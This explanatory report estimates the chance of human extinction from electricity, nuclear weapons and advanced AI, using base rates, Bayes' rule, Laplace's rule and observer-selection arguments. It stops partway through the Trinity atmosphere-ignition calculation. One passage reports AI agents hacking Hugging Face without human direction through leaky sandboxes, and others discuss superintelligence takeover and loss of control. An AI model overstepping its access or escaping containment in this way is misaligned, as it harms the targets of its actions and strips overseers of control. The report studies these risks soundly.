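# The probability of human extinction from nuclear weapons, electricity and advanced AI: base rates and observer selection

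## The three technologies and the quantities being compared

Human extinction means the death of every human being. No technology has caused it, though people have predicted that several would, and they disagree about how reassuring our survival so far should be. This report compares three technologies. Electricity kills people every year, but hardly anyone expects it to kill everyone. A large nuclear war could kill billions, and scientists still dispute how severe its aftermath would be. Advanced AI is harder to assess because the form people fear most, superintelligence (AI that greatly exceeds the best humans at almost all intellectual work), does not exist yet.

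Some writers take comfort from how often people have feared the worst in the past. Kitson (2026), in *Don't panic! It's always been like this!*, writes that an "unnecessary and overblown existential panic" comes with any new technology. In the 1940s, he notes, newspapers called the first electronic computers "the controlled monster" and warned that they might reduce humanity to "degenerate serfs". The Irish Times' *AI apocalypse?* (2026) makes the same argument. The political scientist Mueller (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the persistent survival of cosmic alarmism*, gives more examples of such fears. After the First World War, a British prime minister declared that the next war would wipe out European civilisation, chiefly because of chemical weapons, which armies afterwards almost never used. In 1979 Hans Morgenthau, a leading scholar of international relations, wrote that the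 world was moving "ineluctably" towards a strategic nuclear war.

The reply is that only survivors can draw up such lists. In *Stop trusting the extinction math*, Shendruk (2026) remarks in passing that AI extinction has never happened, "and if it had, we'd all be gone anyways". Shendruk, who is sceptical of AI forecasts, means that nobody has data to base them on. Others use the same fact to argue that a record without extinction is not reassuring, because nobody could observe any other kind.

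Kitson, Mueller and Shendruk all wrote within ten days of an unusual public warning. On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and wrote that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, agreed and put the chance at ">10% within the next decade" (VandeHei and Allen, 2026, *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans*).

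Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on deep learning and now runs AMI Labs, ranks the dangers in the opposite order. In a post written some months before the warnings and cited by Scribner (2026) in *Here's how AI could kill us all*, he called any figure for AI doom a wild guess but judged such an outcome "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust". After the warnings, he told Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, that he is not worried "at all" about AI wiping out humanity. In Seoul on 12 October, he called AI takeover science fiction, according to 박 (2026) in *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*. He argued that AI improves gradually, field by field, so no system will suddenly appear with the power to dominate humanity. He added that developing AI under proper safety standards is safer than building jets.

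### What counts as extinction

Much of the public argument conflates several outcomes, of which extinction has the strictest requirements. *Extinction of the human species* (ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2025) points out that a catastrophe would have to eliminate virtually everyone across the wide range of environments people inhabit, and leave any survivors unable to sustain themselves or reproduce. A catastrophe that a few thousand people survive and recover from is not extinction, however terrible it is.

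A global catastrophe is a disaster that kills a large share of humanity, and here each study sets its own threshold. ÓhÉigeartaigh gives two. Bostrom and Ćirković proposed ten million deaths or ten trillion dollars of damage, while the Global Challenges Foundation uses a tenth of the world's population, which today would be roughly 800 million people. The influenza of 1918 killed somewhere between 1% and 5% of humanity. That makes it a global catastrophe by Bostrom and Ćirković's threshold but not by the Foundation's. (Writers in this field also speak of "existential" risk, which covers extinction but also any permanent ruin of humanity's prospects that leaves people alive.)

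AI takeover means AI systems gaining lasting control over humanity, which may or may not lead to extinction. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) quotes a statement by Paul Christiano, who joined OpenAI's board in September 2026. Christiano expects that if people build superintelligence without better alignment (ways to make AI pursue the goals its makers intend), they "will permanently lose control of it", and then "most people could die". Christiano therefore expects loss of control in that case but describes the deaths only as possible, and the death of most people is not extinction.

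Published figures often fail to separate these outcomes. The blogger Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, over half of whom gave at least a 10% chance to "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The answers don't show how much of that probability was for extinction. Shendruk defines p(doom), the industry's shorthand for such estimates, as the probability that AI causes human extinction, and lists Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, at 10–25%. Scribner, however, describes the same range as his estimate of the chance of "a catastrophic outcome".

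LeCun's ranking has this problem too. A nuclear holocaust would not necessarily cause human extinction, and ÓhÉigeartaigh thinks a nuclear war is unlikely to cause it directly. So the comparison depends on lethality, the chance that an event, once it happens, kills everyone. If, to use invented numbers, the chance of a large nuclear war this century were 20% and one such war in a thousand killed everyone, the chance of extinction from nuclear war would be 0.2 × 0.001, or 1 in 5,000. If the chance of extinction from AI were 1%, it would be one-twentieth as likely as a nuclear war but 50 times as likely as extinction from nuclear war. With those numbers, LeCun would be right about the ranking, but someone who feared extinction would still have more reason to worry about AI.

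### Annual rates and totals

An annual rate is the chance that an event happens in a given year. People tend to quote totals instead (by 2030, within a decade, this century), and totals over different periods do not compare directly. If the annual rate is p, the chance of getting through one year is 1 − p, and the chance of getting through n years in a row is (1 − p)^n. The chance that the event happens at some point in those n years is whatever remains:

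total chance = 1 − (1 − p)^n

We can convert Hubinger's figure to an annual probability, p, by working backwards. If we take it as exactly 10% over ten years, (1 − p)^10 must equal 0.90. The tenth root of 0.90 is about 0.9895, so p is about 0.0105, or 1.05% a year. Dividing 10% by ten gives nearly the same answer. This shortcut works well for small cumulative probabilities but fails for larger ones. For example, a risk of 1% a year for a century gives a cumulative probability of 63%, not 100%.

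The annual rate implied by a 10% chance of extinction depends on the period it covers. Shendruk misstates Hubinger's claim as a greater than 10% chance "by 2030". Over roughly four years, 10% is about 2.6% a year, two and a half times the annual rate in Hubinger's original claim. The philosopher Toby Ord's 2020 book *The Precipice* also put the chance of extinction from unaligned AI at one in ten, but over the coming century, so its annual rate is about 0.1%, a tenth of Hubinger's.

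The formula assumes that p is the same every year. If p varies, the chance of surviving the whole period is the product of the chances of surviving each year, and a single annual figure is only an average. That average may describe AI risk rather poorly. Any danger from superintelligence depends on whether and when someone builds it, so the risk could be close to zero for some years and then concentrated in two or three. Nuclear risk also varies, rising in a crisis and falling after it.

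### Probability for an event that can happen only once

The word "chance" can mean a physical chance or a degree of belief. A physical chance is a property of the set-up, so a fair die has a one in six chance of landing on three whatever anyone thinks. A degree of belief depends on what a person knows. After someone tosses a coin and covers it, the result is already fixed, but an onlooker should still be 50% confident of heads.

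Physical chances show up as frequencies, but a chance of human extinction is hard to check against a frequency. *Is there really a 1 in 6 chance of human extinction* (Stern, 2023) compares it with a weather forecast. Anyone can check a forecaster who gives a one in six chance of rain by collecting all the days with that forecast and seeing whether it rained on a sixth of them. The same check doesn't work for extinction, because there are no further cases to collect after it happens.

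One way around this is to count something related that does repeat. Stern describes how the French scientist Jean-Marc Salotti used the record of impacts on the Moon to estimate the chance that an extinction-sized asteroid will hit the Earth in the next century. Salotti's estimate was about 1 in 300 million, while Ord's figure for extinction by asteroid is 1 in a million. These estimates differ by a factor of 300 even though there is a physical record of impacts, so we might expect large disagreements about risks that have no such record.

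Otherwise the number has to be a degree of belief, which can still have a definite meaning. Being 10% confident of something means finding it exactly as likely as drawing the one black ball from a bag of ten. The event doesn't have to be repeatable for this comparison to work. The psychologist Pinker (2026) makes a similar comparison in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* while mocking Alexander, who has put the chance that AI extinguishes humanity at between one in five and one in three. Pinker remarks that this is more likely than Marco Rubio winning the 2028 Republican nomination. That nomination will also happen only once, and people bet on it without finding the odds meaningless.

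*Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl* (Robbins, 2026) quotes Pinker's better complaint, that such probabilities are "moods with decimal points". A number can have a clear meaning and still rest on very little evidence. Stern distinguishes calibration, which means that things given a 10% chance happen a tenth of the time, from discrimination, which means only that likelier outcomes rank above less likely ones. Nobody can check the calibration of extinction estimates directly, and Stern suggests reading Ord's figures as a ranking. But a ranking doesn't show whether the top risk deserves a tenth of a government's attention or a millionth. Refusing to give a number is also uninformative. Lila Ibrahim of Google DeepMind told Fortune (2026) that the chance of AI causing extinction is "not zero" and that anything beyond that would be guessing, but on a strict reading "not zero" could describe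 electricity too.

The same probability of extinction can also express different beliefs, and this ambiguity affects AI more than the other two technologies. According to Axios, a 10% p(doom) inside an AI lab can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty. Suppose one person thinks every superintelligence has a separate 10% chance of killing everyone. Another thinks superintelligence is either almost always fatal or almost always harmless, and gives harmless a 90% chance. Both would say about 10% for the first superintelligence. If it arrives and everyone lives, the first person should still say 10% for the next one, but the second should now be nearly sure that superintelligence is almost always harmless.

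### Base rates and Bayes' rule

Most estimates start from a base rate, which is how often an outcome has occurred among past cases of the same kind. The estimated chance of dying in a plane crash, for example, comes from a century of flights. The set of past cases is the reference class, and the choice of class can by itself determine the answer. No technology has caused human extinction, so that count is zero in every class. Kitson and Mueller instead count alarming predictions and find that they have generally failed. This is a reasonable thing to count, but it measures the forecasters' accuracy, and a technology can be dangerous even if the people who warned about it exaggerated.

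Bayes' rule, named after the English statistician Thomas Bayes, gives the way to move from a starting estimate to a revised one. Its simplest form uses odds, which set the chance of one hypothesis against the chance of another:

revised odds = starting odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is under one hypothesis than under the other. Suppose you wonder whether the neighbours are away. They travel about one week in five, so the starting odds are 1 to 4. At nine in the evening you see that their windows are dark. The chance of dark windows is 90% if they are away and perhaps 30% if they are at home, since they sometimes go out to dinner. The likelihood ratio is 90/30, or 3. Multiplying the starting odds by 3 gives 3 to 4, or a 43% chance that they are away, up from 20%. If the lights run on a timer, the windows look the same whether or not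 anyone is home, so the ratio is 1 and the odds stay at 1 to 4.

Mueller jokes that if humanity is still here in ten years, the AI alarmists will "proclaim triumphally that they were 90 percent right". Survival has a probability of 0.9 if the chance of extinction over the decade is 10%, and about 1 if the danger is negligible. The ratio is 0.9, so by Bayes' rule someone who began with even odds between the two views would lower the probability of the alarming one from 50% to about 47%. A decade of survival is therefore only weak evidence against a 10% risk. It would have been strong evidence against a claim like Morgenthau's, had he put a date on it, because a war that nothing can prevent leaves hardly any probability for peace. Those who stress observer selection would reject even the small update from 0.9, because they think survivors would observe humanity's survival whichever view was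 right.

### The evidence for each technology

Electricity has a long record, with public supplies dating from the 1880s, and the way it does harm is understood. It kills by passing through a body or by starting a fire, and in both cases the victims are near the fault.

ÓhÉigeartaigh gives a figure of about 12,500 nuclear warheads in the world as of 2023, nearly nine-tenths of them American or Russian, down from a peak of over 70,000 in the 1980s. Researchers can use such figures to calculate what a nuclear war might do, though they disagree about the smoke and famine it would cause. The frequency of such wars is harder to estimate, because the only nuclear attacks in war were the two on Japan in 1945 and no large nuclear war has ever taken place.

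Superintelligence has no track record; there are only incidents with weaker systems. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents hacked the AI company Hugging Face without human direction. LeCun told Forlini that the agents did "exactly what they've been asked to do" and that the sandboxes, the sealed environments meant to contain them, were "leaky and horribly designed". Someone who puts that incident in the same reference class as a superintelligence escaping human control will learn a good deal from it, while LeCun, who attributes it to bad engineering, learns almost nothing from it about extinction.

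## What a record with no extinctions can establish

If we set aside for now the worry that survivors could only ever observe survival, we can treat the absence of extinctions like any other run of cases without a disaster. Doctors often have to interpret such runs. During the boom in keyhole surgery, surgeons reported series of operations in which no patient had died. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) reminded them that a complication absent from a series can still happen to a later patient, and recommended a simple formula for estimating how common it might be.

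### The rule of three

Let p be the chance of a disaster in one trial, where a trial can be an operation, a year or an invention. If the trials are independent and p never changes, the chance of a clean record over n trials is again (1 − p)^n. The larger p is, the less likely a clean record becomes. By convention, statisticians reject any value of p that would produce a record this clean less than 5% of the time. The largest value they keep satisfies

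(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking the natural logarithm of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is very nearly −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p. So np is about 3, and

upper bound on p ≈ 3/n

If an event hasn't happened in n years, the 95% upper bound on its yearly probability is about 3/n. This is the rule of three, which Eypasch and colleagues recommend for n above 30. The world has gone 81 years since 1945 without a large nuclear war, so the bound is 3/81, or about 3.7% a year. The record effectively rules out a steady risk of 10% a year, since the chance of getting through those 81 years would then have been about 1 in 5,000.

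But 3.7% is only an upper bound, and the true risk could be far lower. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) gives the example of a new contrast agent, a substance that radiologists give patients before a scan. The old agent causes a serious reaction in 15 patients out of 10,000, and the new one has caused none in its first 167. The rule of three gives a bound of 1.8% for the new agent, twelve times the old agent's risk. This is no reason to think the new agent is worse, since the old one would also cause no serious reactions in 167 patients about 78% of the time.

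Using the rule-of-three bound as a cautious estimate can make a risk look too small. Smith's newborn daughter was the first baby to test positive for a rare metabolic disorder in a screening programme, after about 13,000 correct negatives. Using the bound as the test's false-positive rate put her chance of having the disorder below 2%. Winkler and colleagues estimated a false-positive rate less than a third of the bound, which raised her chance to 5.3%. According to *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed*, combining several such bounds also compounds their pessimism. So multiplying an upper bound on the chance of nuclear war by an upper bound on its lethality would not give a sensible estimate of extinction risk.

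### Laplace's rule and the Jeffreys prior

An estimate requires a prior, which is a judgement of how plausible each value of p was before anyone looked at the record. In the eighteenth century the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace used a uniform prior, with every value of p from 0 to 1 equally plausible. This leads to his rule of succession:

chance of the event in the next trial = 1/(n + 2)

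Darts thrown at random at a line from 0 to 1 show why. The first dart marks p. Each later dart is a trial, and a disaster happens if it lands to the left of the mark, which has a chance of exactly p. After n trials without a disaster, the mark is the leftmost of n + 1 darts, so the next dart causes a disaster only if it lands further left. Whatever the order of the earlier darts, the next one is equally likely to take any of the n + 2 positions among them, so the chance that it lands leftmost is 1/(n + 2). After 81 years without a large nuclear war, the chance of one in the next year is 1/83, or about 1.2%.

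The Jeffreys prior puts more weight on values of p near 0 and 1. The estimate becomes 0.5/(n + 1), which is 0.5/82, or about 0.6% a year.

Either prior works like an imaginary record added to the real one. The uniform prior adds one disaster in two trials, and the Jeffreys prior adds half a disaster in one trial. Since the real record contains no disasters, the numerator of each estimate comes entirely from the prior. Laplace's estimate is therefore about twice the Jeffreys estimate, and it still would be after another thousand years without a disaster.

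Statisticians call these priors "noninformative", but Winkler and colleagues object that both put half their probability on values of p above 0.5. For nuclear war, this means starting from even odds that the annual risk is over 50%. *Limitations of Laplace's rule of succession* similarly objects that when n is zero, Laplace's rule gives a 50% chance of nuclear war in the first year. If we count in months instead, it gives 50% for the first month and 92% for the first year.

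The proposed remedy is to use 1/(n + M + 2), choosing M to give a reasonable starting estimate. For nuclear war, M might be based on how often the two most powerful countries have fought all-out wars. With an illustrative M of 50, the estimate for next year falls from 1.2% to 0.75%. The starting estimate can matter much more when the record is short. For the new contrast agent, Laplace's rule gives a 0.59% chance that the next patient has a serious reaction. Winkler and colleagues built a prior around the old agent's known risk and got 0.022%.

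The estimate still depends on the length chosen for a trial. Sevilla and Erdil (2022), in *A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule*, imagine a region that has had no earthquakes for a decade. If the decade counts as one trial, Laplace's rule gives a two-thirds chance that the next decade will also have none. If it counts as ten yearly trials, the chance is 11/21, or about 52%, and shorter trials bring it closer to one half. Sevilla and Erdil recommend using the limit as trials become ever shorter. After T years without an event, the chance of t more such years is T/(T + t). For a large nuclear war, this still gives a 1.2% chance next year and a 50% chance within the next 81 years.

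### Counting technologies instead of years

We could also treat each invention as a trial that humanity survived, but it isn't obvious how many trials there have been. We might count ten if we include only inventions that transformed war or the economy, or a million if we include every new device.

| Inventions counted | 95% upper bound | Laplace's rule | Jeffreys prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 8.3% | 4.5% |
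| 1,000 | 0.3% | 0.1% | 0.05% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0003% | 0.0001% | 0.00005% |

(The bound for ten inventions comes from the exact equation, because 3/n is inaccurate for so few.)

These bounds can all hold at once. Suppose that only ten of the million inventions could have killed everyone, and each had a 26% chance of doing so. The average risk over the million would be 2.6 in a million, which is below the bound in the bottom row. Adding zips, bicycles and aspirin to the count lowers the average without making the ten dangerous inventions any safer. The formulas only work if the trials carry similar risks of extinction, which isn't true of a set that includes both bicycles and hydrogen bombs.

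The AI researcher Steinhardt, in *Base Rates for Catastrophe*, tries to avoid this problem by looking at what past disasters had in common. He counts events that killed at least 1% of humanity within a decade and finds eleven since 1500, all of them wars, famines or epidemics. Since many technologies have appeared and none has caused such a catastrophe, he argues that being new is not enough to put a technology far above the base rate. A resemblance to the historical causes, such as an ability to copy itself, should raise our estimate. This seems better than counting every invention, but the claim that no technology has caused such a catastrophe depends on how we assign blame. Both world wars are on his list, and industrial weapons did much of the killing in them.

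### The urn of inventions

*The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (Nick Bostrom, 2019) compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. White balls are beneficial technologies, and grey balls are moderately harmful or mixed ones. A black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Humanity has not drawn a black ball so far, but it keeps inventing technologies and can't uninvent them.

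The vulnerable world hypothesis is, loosely, that the urn contains at least one black ball. In Bostrom's fuller version, continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world adopts much stronger policing and global governance. A black ball need not cause extinction, because Bostrom counts civilisation as devastated if at least 15% of the world's population dies, or if world output falls by more than half for over a decade.

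Bostrom attributes the record so far to luck rather than human wisdom. His main example is the atomic bomb, which requires several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, both hard to make. He imagines a world in which a sheet of glass, a piece of metal and a battery would have been enough. Physicists in 1933 had no way of knowing that a bomb would be harder to make than that.

How lucky we have been depends on how many black balls the urn contains. If one ball in a thousand is black, the chance of drawing a thousand balls and getting no black ones is 37%. If one in a million is black, the chance is 99.9%, and we needed hardly any luck. The record is decent evidence against a high proportion of black balls, but the hypothesis is true if the urn contains even one, and safe draws can't rule that out unless they nearly empty the urn. Bostrom treats the hypothesis as an open question,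 but thinks it would be unreasonable to be at all confident that it is false.

In *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, the physicist Michael Nielsen (2023) contrasts Bostrom's hypothesis with a "Friendly World Hypothesis", on which humanity is extremely unlikely ever to acquire capabilities that make its end nearly inevitable. He doubts that anyone can test Bostrom's hypothesis in the usual way, because it concerns all possible future technologies. He also suspects that people will never discover most possible technologies. If so, a technology that would by default destroy the civilization that discovered it, which Bostrom calls a black ball, could be possible but never be discovered.

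Nielsen's most useful point is that understanding can lead people to things chance hasn't produced. His example is Ice-9, a form of ice in a Kurt Vonnegut novel that freezes any water it touches. One argument against its existence is that chance would have produced it by now and we wouldn't be here. Nielsen replies that billions of years of random motion have tried only a tiny fraction of the ways to arrange water molecules, whereas someone who understood water well enough could go straight to the dangerous ones. He doesn't think Ice-9 is likely, but new weapons usually come from a search guided by better understanding, so a long record without such an accident is weak evidence about what that search might find.

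Nielsen also imagines a planet with a carbon dioxide atmosphere and sands made of magnesium grains, each with a thin inert coating. Its inhabitants have never seen a fire. Once they learn enough chemistry to make some oxygen and a strong spark, they could set the sands alight, and the fire would keep spreading because burning magnesium can take oxygen from carbon dioxide. Before then, they could apply the rule of three to thousands of years without a fire and get a low upper bound on the yearly risk. Nielsen has made only basic checks of the chemistry, but his example shows how a perfect safety record could result from not knowing how to cause a disaster.

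Both writers see limits to the urn picture. Bostrom suggests adding textures that hint at a ball's colour, and elastic bands that pull other balls out with it. Nielsen argues that a ball's colour can change after people have drawn it, because a technology's danger depends on everything else a civilisation has. Fire, for example, is much less dangerous in a city with a fire brigade.

### The assumption of a constant rate

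The three formulas assume that p is the same in every trial, but our estimate of it need not be. *A nuclear war forecast is not a coin flip* compares two forecasters who both start with a 5% annual chance of nuclear war. One is certain of that figure and so must give a century without war a probability of 0.6%. The other is unsure of it and would lower it as peaceful years went by, which raises the probability of a peaceful century to 17%. The second approach is more sensible, but it still treats the underlying risk as constant.

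If the risk can change from year to year, a clean record limits only the total risk over the whole period. Let r be the rate in a given year, so that the chance of getting through that year is e^(−r). (For small risks, r and p are almost equal.) The chance of a clean record is then e^(−R), where R is the sum of the yearly rates, and the 5% test requires R to be no more than about 3. If the rate is the same in each of n years, its limit is again 3/n. If the rate grows by 10% a year, most of the total falls in the recent years, and the limit on next year's rate never drops below 0.3, a 26% chance of disaster, however long the clean record is. If the rate doubles every year, the limit never drops below 3, a 95% chance.

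A technology's danger can grow like this as it becomes more powerful, so years of harmless chatbots are weak evidence about superintelligence. A comment on *Limitations of Laplace's rule of succession* raises the same problem for forecasts of AI progress, since improving technology should make advanced AI more likely each year. Another comment, on *A nuclear war forecast is not a coin flip*, calls AI a "step risk", meaning a risk tied to a particular transition. If that is right, the years before the transition hardly count as trials.

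Nuclear weapons don't fit the constant-rate assumption well either. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949, so only one country had nuclear weapons for the first four of the 81 years.

Years may not be the right unit for measuring the length of the record. Steinhardt notes that world economic output doubled as many times between 1900 and today as between the year 0 and 1900. If danger keeps pace with economic growth, the period since 1900 should count for as much as the nineteen centuries before it. He doesn't think the record of catastrophes fits that pattern, but he hasn't analysed it in detail.

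### One in a thousand or one in a billion

Even if the annual risk is constant, 81 years is a short record. Suppose one person puts the annual chance of extinction from nuclear weapons at 1 in 1,000 and another puts it at 1 in a billion. The chance of surviving 81 years is 92% on the first estimate and almost exactly 100% on the second. By Bayes' rule, someone who began with even odds between them should now assign a 48% probability to the higher estimate. It would take about 3,000 years without extinction to reject a risk of 1 in 1,000 at the usual 5% level, and about 3 billion to bring the upper bound down to 1 in a billion. Humanity's 200,000 years of survival don't add evidence about this risk, because nuclear weapons existed for only the last 81 of them.

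With eight billion people alive, an extinction risk of 1 in 1,000 a year means eight million expected deaths a year, and a risk of 1 in a billion means eight. *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* (Kent, 2003) applies this arithmetic to the fear that a particle collider at Brookhaven in the United States might create a form of matter that would consume the Earth. Cosmic rays cause similar collisions in space, so physicists could use a far longer record. One group used the Moon's survival for 4.5 billion years, but its upper bounds on the risk still ranged from 1 in 100,000 to 2 in 100 billion, depending on the assumptions. Another group used observations of exploding stars and described a bound of 2 in 100 million over the collider's ten-year life as safe. Kent points out that this bound allows for up to 120 expected deaths, and that such figures are bounds on the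 risk, not estimates of it.

The Brookhaven physicists also had theoretical reasons to think that the dangerous matter could not form, and one group considered those reasons sufficient on their own. But Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, warn that a calculated probability holds only if the argument behind it is sound. Scientists predicted that the Castle Bravo nuclear test in 1954 would yield 4 to 8 megatons, but it yielded 15 because they had wrongly assumed that one isotope of lithium would not contribute. Suppose an argument puts the annual risk of extinction at 1 in a billion, but there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that it contains a serious mistake. If the risk given a mistake is 1 in 1,000, the possibility of a mistake contributes a risk of 1 in a million, a thousand times the calculated figure.

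## Electricity: a near-zero estimate from how the harm works

After about 145 years of public electricity supplies without an extinction, the rule of three gives an upper bound of roughly 2% a year on the chance that electricity kills everyone. Hardly anyone thinks the risk is close to that high. Their confidence comes from knowing how electricity kills people and seeing that none of those ways could reach everybody, since the record alone can't support it.

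### Contact, fire and independence

To get a fatal shock, a person has to touch something live or come close enough for the current to jump the gap. Unlike a virus, a shock does not reproduce. Electrical fires do spread, but they stop when they run out of fuel or firefighters put them out.

Deaths from electricity are also largely independent of one another. Unlike an infection in an epidemic, which makes further infections more likely, an electrocution in Delhi has no effect on the odds of one in Mumbai. The official tables in *Accidental Deaths & Suicides in India 2023* list 13,837 cases of electrocution, which killed 13,835 people and injured 154. That is about one death per case, so accidents that kill many people at once must be rare.

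That toll is about one death a year for every 100,000 Indians. Suppose everyone on Earth ran the same risk, and each death were independent of the others. The chance that all eight billion people would die in the same year would be 1 in 100,000 multiplied by itself eight billion times, which is a decimal point followed by about 40 billion zeros and then a 1. This is a poor estimate of the extinction risk because it assumes that nothing could strike everyone at once. But it does show that ordinary accidents, however common, add almost nothing to that risk, so any real risk has to come from a common cause.

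### The death toll today

The Indian tables list another 1,673 deaths in 2023 from fires started by short circuits. *Steady rise in electricity-related fatality rates in India* (Sheth, Gupta and Nhalur, 2025) gives a higher total of over 18,000, which includes lightning deaths. Electrocution accounted for 3.4% of 459,954 accidental deaths in 2024, or about 15,600, according to Vision IAS's *NCRB Report Provides Comprehensive Accounts of Fatalities* (2026).

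*Electrocutions Associated With Consumer Products* (Hanway, Massie and Seebruck, 2023) reports about 300 electrocutions a year in the United States between 2018 and 2020, about 100 of them involving consumer products. An Indian is therefore about ten times as likely as an American to die by electrocution, although the average American uses several times as much electricity. The U.S. Fire Administration estimates that home fires caused by electrical faults killed 305 people in 2023.

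So the danger depends heavily on the wiring and on who can touch it, not just on how much power people use. Sheth and colleagues report that 61% of India's electrical accidents in 2025 happened on distribution networks, the lines that bring power to homes and businesses. At the distribution companies they examined, more than nine in ten victims were consumers or other members of the public.

American homes have become safer. In 1990, some 900 people in the country died in electrical home fires and 300 were electrocuted in or around the home, according to *Consumers Can Prevent Home Electrical Fires*, a notice from the federal product-safety agency, CPSC. The fire figure includes deaths in fires involving electric cookers, so it isn't strictly comparable with the recent one. Nielsen (2026), in *Which Future?*, points out that companies have a strong incentive not to sell toasters that electrocute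 their customers. He thinks markets supply safety less well when the harm takes years to show or falls on third parties.

New uses of electricity still kill people. The leading product category in Hanway and colleagues' records for 2018 to 2020 was fractal wood burning, in which hobbyists use high voltage, often from microwave oven parts, to burn patterns into wood. It killed at least 54 people in those three years. The danger is serious, but it is almost entirely limited to the people who try it.

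### The fears of the 1880s and 1890s

By the late 1880s, telegraph, telephone and lighting wires hung tangled over New York's streets, and some carried thousands of volts. In October 1889 a current killed a lineman named John Feeks in front of a lunchtime crowd as he worked on low-voltage wires that should have been harmless. One of the wires had touched a high-voltage lighting line some distance away. The next month Thomas Edison, whose company sold direct current, published an article arguing for a ban on its rival, alternating current. After electricians wired the White House in 1891, President Benjamin Harrison and his wife reportedly refused to touch the switches.

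Much of this fear was reasonable. The insulation was poor, and Feeks's death showed that a fault in one street could kill a man in another. New York responded by cutting down wires and forcing companies to put them underground. Overhead lines are still the main electrical danger at work, and the American electrical-safety foundation ESFI (2026) attributes 49% of workplace electrical deaths between 2011 and 2024 to contact with them. Edison was wrong that alternating current was too dangerous to use, but his warning doesn't belong on a list of failed predictions of doom, because it was about deaths in streets and houses, not the end of humanity.

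### Losing the grid

Unlike ordinary accidents, a grid failure can affect everyone connected to the grid at once. In July 2012 more than 600 million Indians lost power, though most had it back within a day. A long failure is much more dangerous. After Hurricane Maria in 2017, parts of Puerto Rico had no power for most of a year, and researchers commissioned by its government estimated 2,975 excess deaths in the first six months. That is about one resident in 1,100, and it includes deaths from the storm itself. But Puerto Rico had outside help, which a world without power would not have.

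A geomagnetic storm could cause a wider failure. Eruptions on the Sun disturb the Earth's magnetic field, which drives currents through long power lines and can damage transformers. In March 1989 such a storm shut down Quebec's grid within two minutes and left six million people without power for about nine hours. A stronger storm struck in 1859, before there were power grids. Large transformers can take more than a year to replace, so a storm as strong as the one in 1859 could conceivably leave whole regions without power for months today.

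The electromagnetic pulse from a nuclear explosion high above the atmosphere can also damage a grid. An American test in 1962 put out streetlights in Hawaii, some 1,400 kilometres away. In 2008 William Graham, who chaired a congressional commission on the threat, told a House committee that without its infrastructure the United States could probably support around 30 million people, a tenth of its population, as a mainly rural economy. His estimate was rough and very pessimistic.

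Even so, it falls well short of extinction. If nine-tenths of the world's population died, about 800 million people would be left, roughly as many as were alive in 1750. Something like 700 million people have no electricity at home today, and many of them already grow food and fetch water without it. A grid failure would harm them indirectly, through the loss of trade, fertiliser and medicine. The survivors would also tend to be the people with land, wells and animals, so the last tenth of the population would be much less likely to die than the first nine-tenths. A collapse might set off wars or reactor accidents, which could add to the toll. But the loss of electricity alone would return people to the conditions humanity lived in for nearly all of its history.

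### Which technology to charge with a risk

Electricity also makes other dangerous technologies possible. AI needs electricity, so if AI killed everyone, we could say electricity had made it possible. But by that test, electricity, steel and farming would also be responsible for every modern war. Nielsen gives the example of quantum mechanics, which contributed to molecular biology and semiconductors as well as to nuclear weapons.

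A more useful rule is to attribute a risk to the technology whose removal would eliminate it with the least harm to everything else. Giving up either electricity or superintelligence would prevent a takeover by superintelligence, but giving up superintelligence would let us keep electricity, so we attribute that risk to AI. A pulse attack requires both a grid and a nuclear weapon, and losing the grid would be worse, so we attribute that risk to nuclear weapons. The risk from a solar storm stays with electricity because no other technology is involved. If one technology makes another more dangerous, we attribute the increase to the first. For example, if AI raised the chance of an engineered pandemic from 1% to 3% (invented numbers), we would attribute the extra two percentage points to AI.

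This rule is meant for comparing technologies that already exist or that someone might now choose to build. It would be less suitable for someone in 1880 who could foresee everything and was deciding whether the world should have electricity. Choosing electricity would also bring computers, so the later risks and benefits would both count.

### Could a bomb ignite the atmosphere?

During the Second World War, physicists used their knowledge of a mechanism to assess a danger that had no track record. Edward Teller, who worked on the American atomic bomb project, worried that an explosion might make the nitrogen in the air undergo nuclear fusion. If each heated region released enough energy to heat the next, the reaction could spread around the planet. According to Scientific American's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*, Teller raised this with colleagues including Hans Bethe, who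 headed the project's theoretical division. *Nuclear physics of Alex Zhao's comment*, a forum post, says the physicists had rejected the idea before they tested the first bomb in July 1945. It describes as "entirely false" the popular story that they ran the test without knowing whether everyone would die.

Teller, Emil Konopinski and Cloyd Marvin set out the calculation in a 1946 report. They compared the energy fusion would add to the hot air with the energy the air would lose. The main loss comes from fast electrons, which give off radiation that escapes because air is transparent to it. When they were unsure of a figure, they chose one that exaggerated the danger. For example, they assumed that nitrogen nuclei would react as readily as their size allowed and that all the energy would stay where it was released.

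The losses were still larger than the gains at every temperature. The three physicists wrote in their summary that losses to radiation "always overcompensate the gains due to the reactions", as quoted in Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*. But the margin shrank as the temperature rose, and a little above 100 billion degrees the losses were only about 1.6 times the gains.

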